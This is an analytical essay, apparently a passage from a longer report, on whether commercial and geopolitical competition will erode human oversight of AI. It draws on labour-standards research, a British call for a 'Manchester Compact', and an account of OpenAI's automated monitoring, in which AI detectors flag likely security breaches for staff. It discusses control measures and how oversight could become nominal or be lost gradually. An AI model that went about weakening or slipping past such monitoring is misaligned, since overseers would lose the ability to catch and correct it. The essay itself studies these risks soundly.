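*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although agreement might be difficult. Altman may have feared falling behind if OpenAI paused alone, but he may also have believed that one company's pause would do little to make the world safer.

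### Britain asks for an agreement

On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four proposed guardrails cover human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

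This resembles the old argument for labour treaties, but Burnham's main stated concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The government's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A dangerous AI system could harm people outside the country that built it, so a government would have reason to seek an agreement even if it did not fear losing business. The call therefore shows that Britain wants cooperation, but not that competition had made it loosen its own oversight.

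An agreement would need monitoring and penalties if companies face a prisoner's dilemma, but a credible promise might be enough if a company would gain little by cutting oversight while its rivals kept theirs. The public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic fit either case, because they describe the disadvantage of holding back alone but do not show what each company would do if its rivals also held back.

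Verification would help in both cases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI models based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A shared measure could show when a model had reached an agreed level of capability, but not whether people still controlled how others used the model.

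### A person on paper

As with labour standards, written rules about human control may be a poor guide to practice. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every insurance claim. A reviewer with 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but a reviewer with 4,000 has about 7 seconds. The insurer could still report that a person had approved every decision. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, describes a "passive" loss of control that could occur if people stopped exercising appropriate oversight.

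Even careful oversight may involve little human attention. In OpenAI's monitoring system, automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff get an urgent alert if the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes. This probably catches more problems than people could catch by reading everything, but human control then depends on AI systems detecting the right problems.

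Large customers could raise standards of human oversight, as some clothing buyers have raised labour standards. A bank might refuse to buy software unless its supplier kept records of who reviewed important decisions and how often they overruled the AI system. But human oversight, like most labour standards, concerns how work is done, and a customer cannot tell from a loan decision whether anyone considered it properly. Suppliers might do well in an audit because they keep good records rather than because they exercise real control. Customers who care only about speed and price would add to the pressure to delegate.

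The number of competitors matters too. In Im and McLaren's model, adding many similar host countries weakens bargaining rights. If the same holds for AI, pressure may be stronger among the thousands of firms that use AI to offer nearly identical services than among the few companies that develop the leading models. Evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI would then understate the pressure on small freight brokers, for example.

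### Why the labour record may be a poor guide

The best test of export competition found no race to the bottom in union rights, even though the argument for one is plausible. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that competition will force people out of decisions. But it gives less support for expecting people to stay in control, because the gains from delegating to AI could be much larger than those from weakening union rights.

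A country that loses clothing orders may win others later, but an armed force that reacts too slowly could lose a war. None of the labour studies examines military rivalry, so they provide little evidence about whether governments would keep people in charge of weapons.

AI delegation may also be harder to reverse than weak labour enforcement. Colombia hired many more labour inspectors in a single year when a trade agreement depended on it. An organisation that had stopped training people to do a job could need much longer to restore human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they anticipate automation, even before AI can do the work.

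They also argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on human work, taxes and cooperation. A factory needs its workers, so they can hurt its owner by striking. If AI systems replace them, they lose that leverage, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them. Competition could therefore weaken the groups most likely to demand the return of oversight. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can still halt its systems and tighten controls, but halting them would be harder for a society that no longer had people able to take over the work.

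Finally, labour researchers have decades of data, including on union rights in more than 100 countries, but AI agents capable of extended work are too new to have a comparable record. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. To test for a race, researchers would also need to know which firms compete with each other and whether firms reduce oversight after their rivals do.

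If one country passed a law requiring human approval of loans, researchers could check whether its lenders lost customers to less regulated foreign competitors, and whether other governments then avoided or repealed similar rules. Researchers would also need to measure how long reviewers spent on each loan and how often they changed the decision, because a count of approvals would not show whether reviewers had assessed the loans or merely signed them off. Counts of reported failures could also be misleading, as counts of labour abuses can be.
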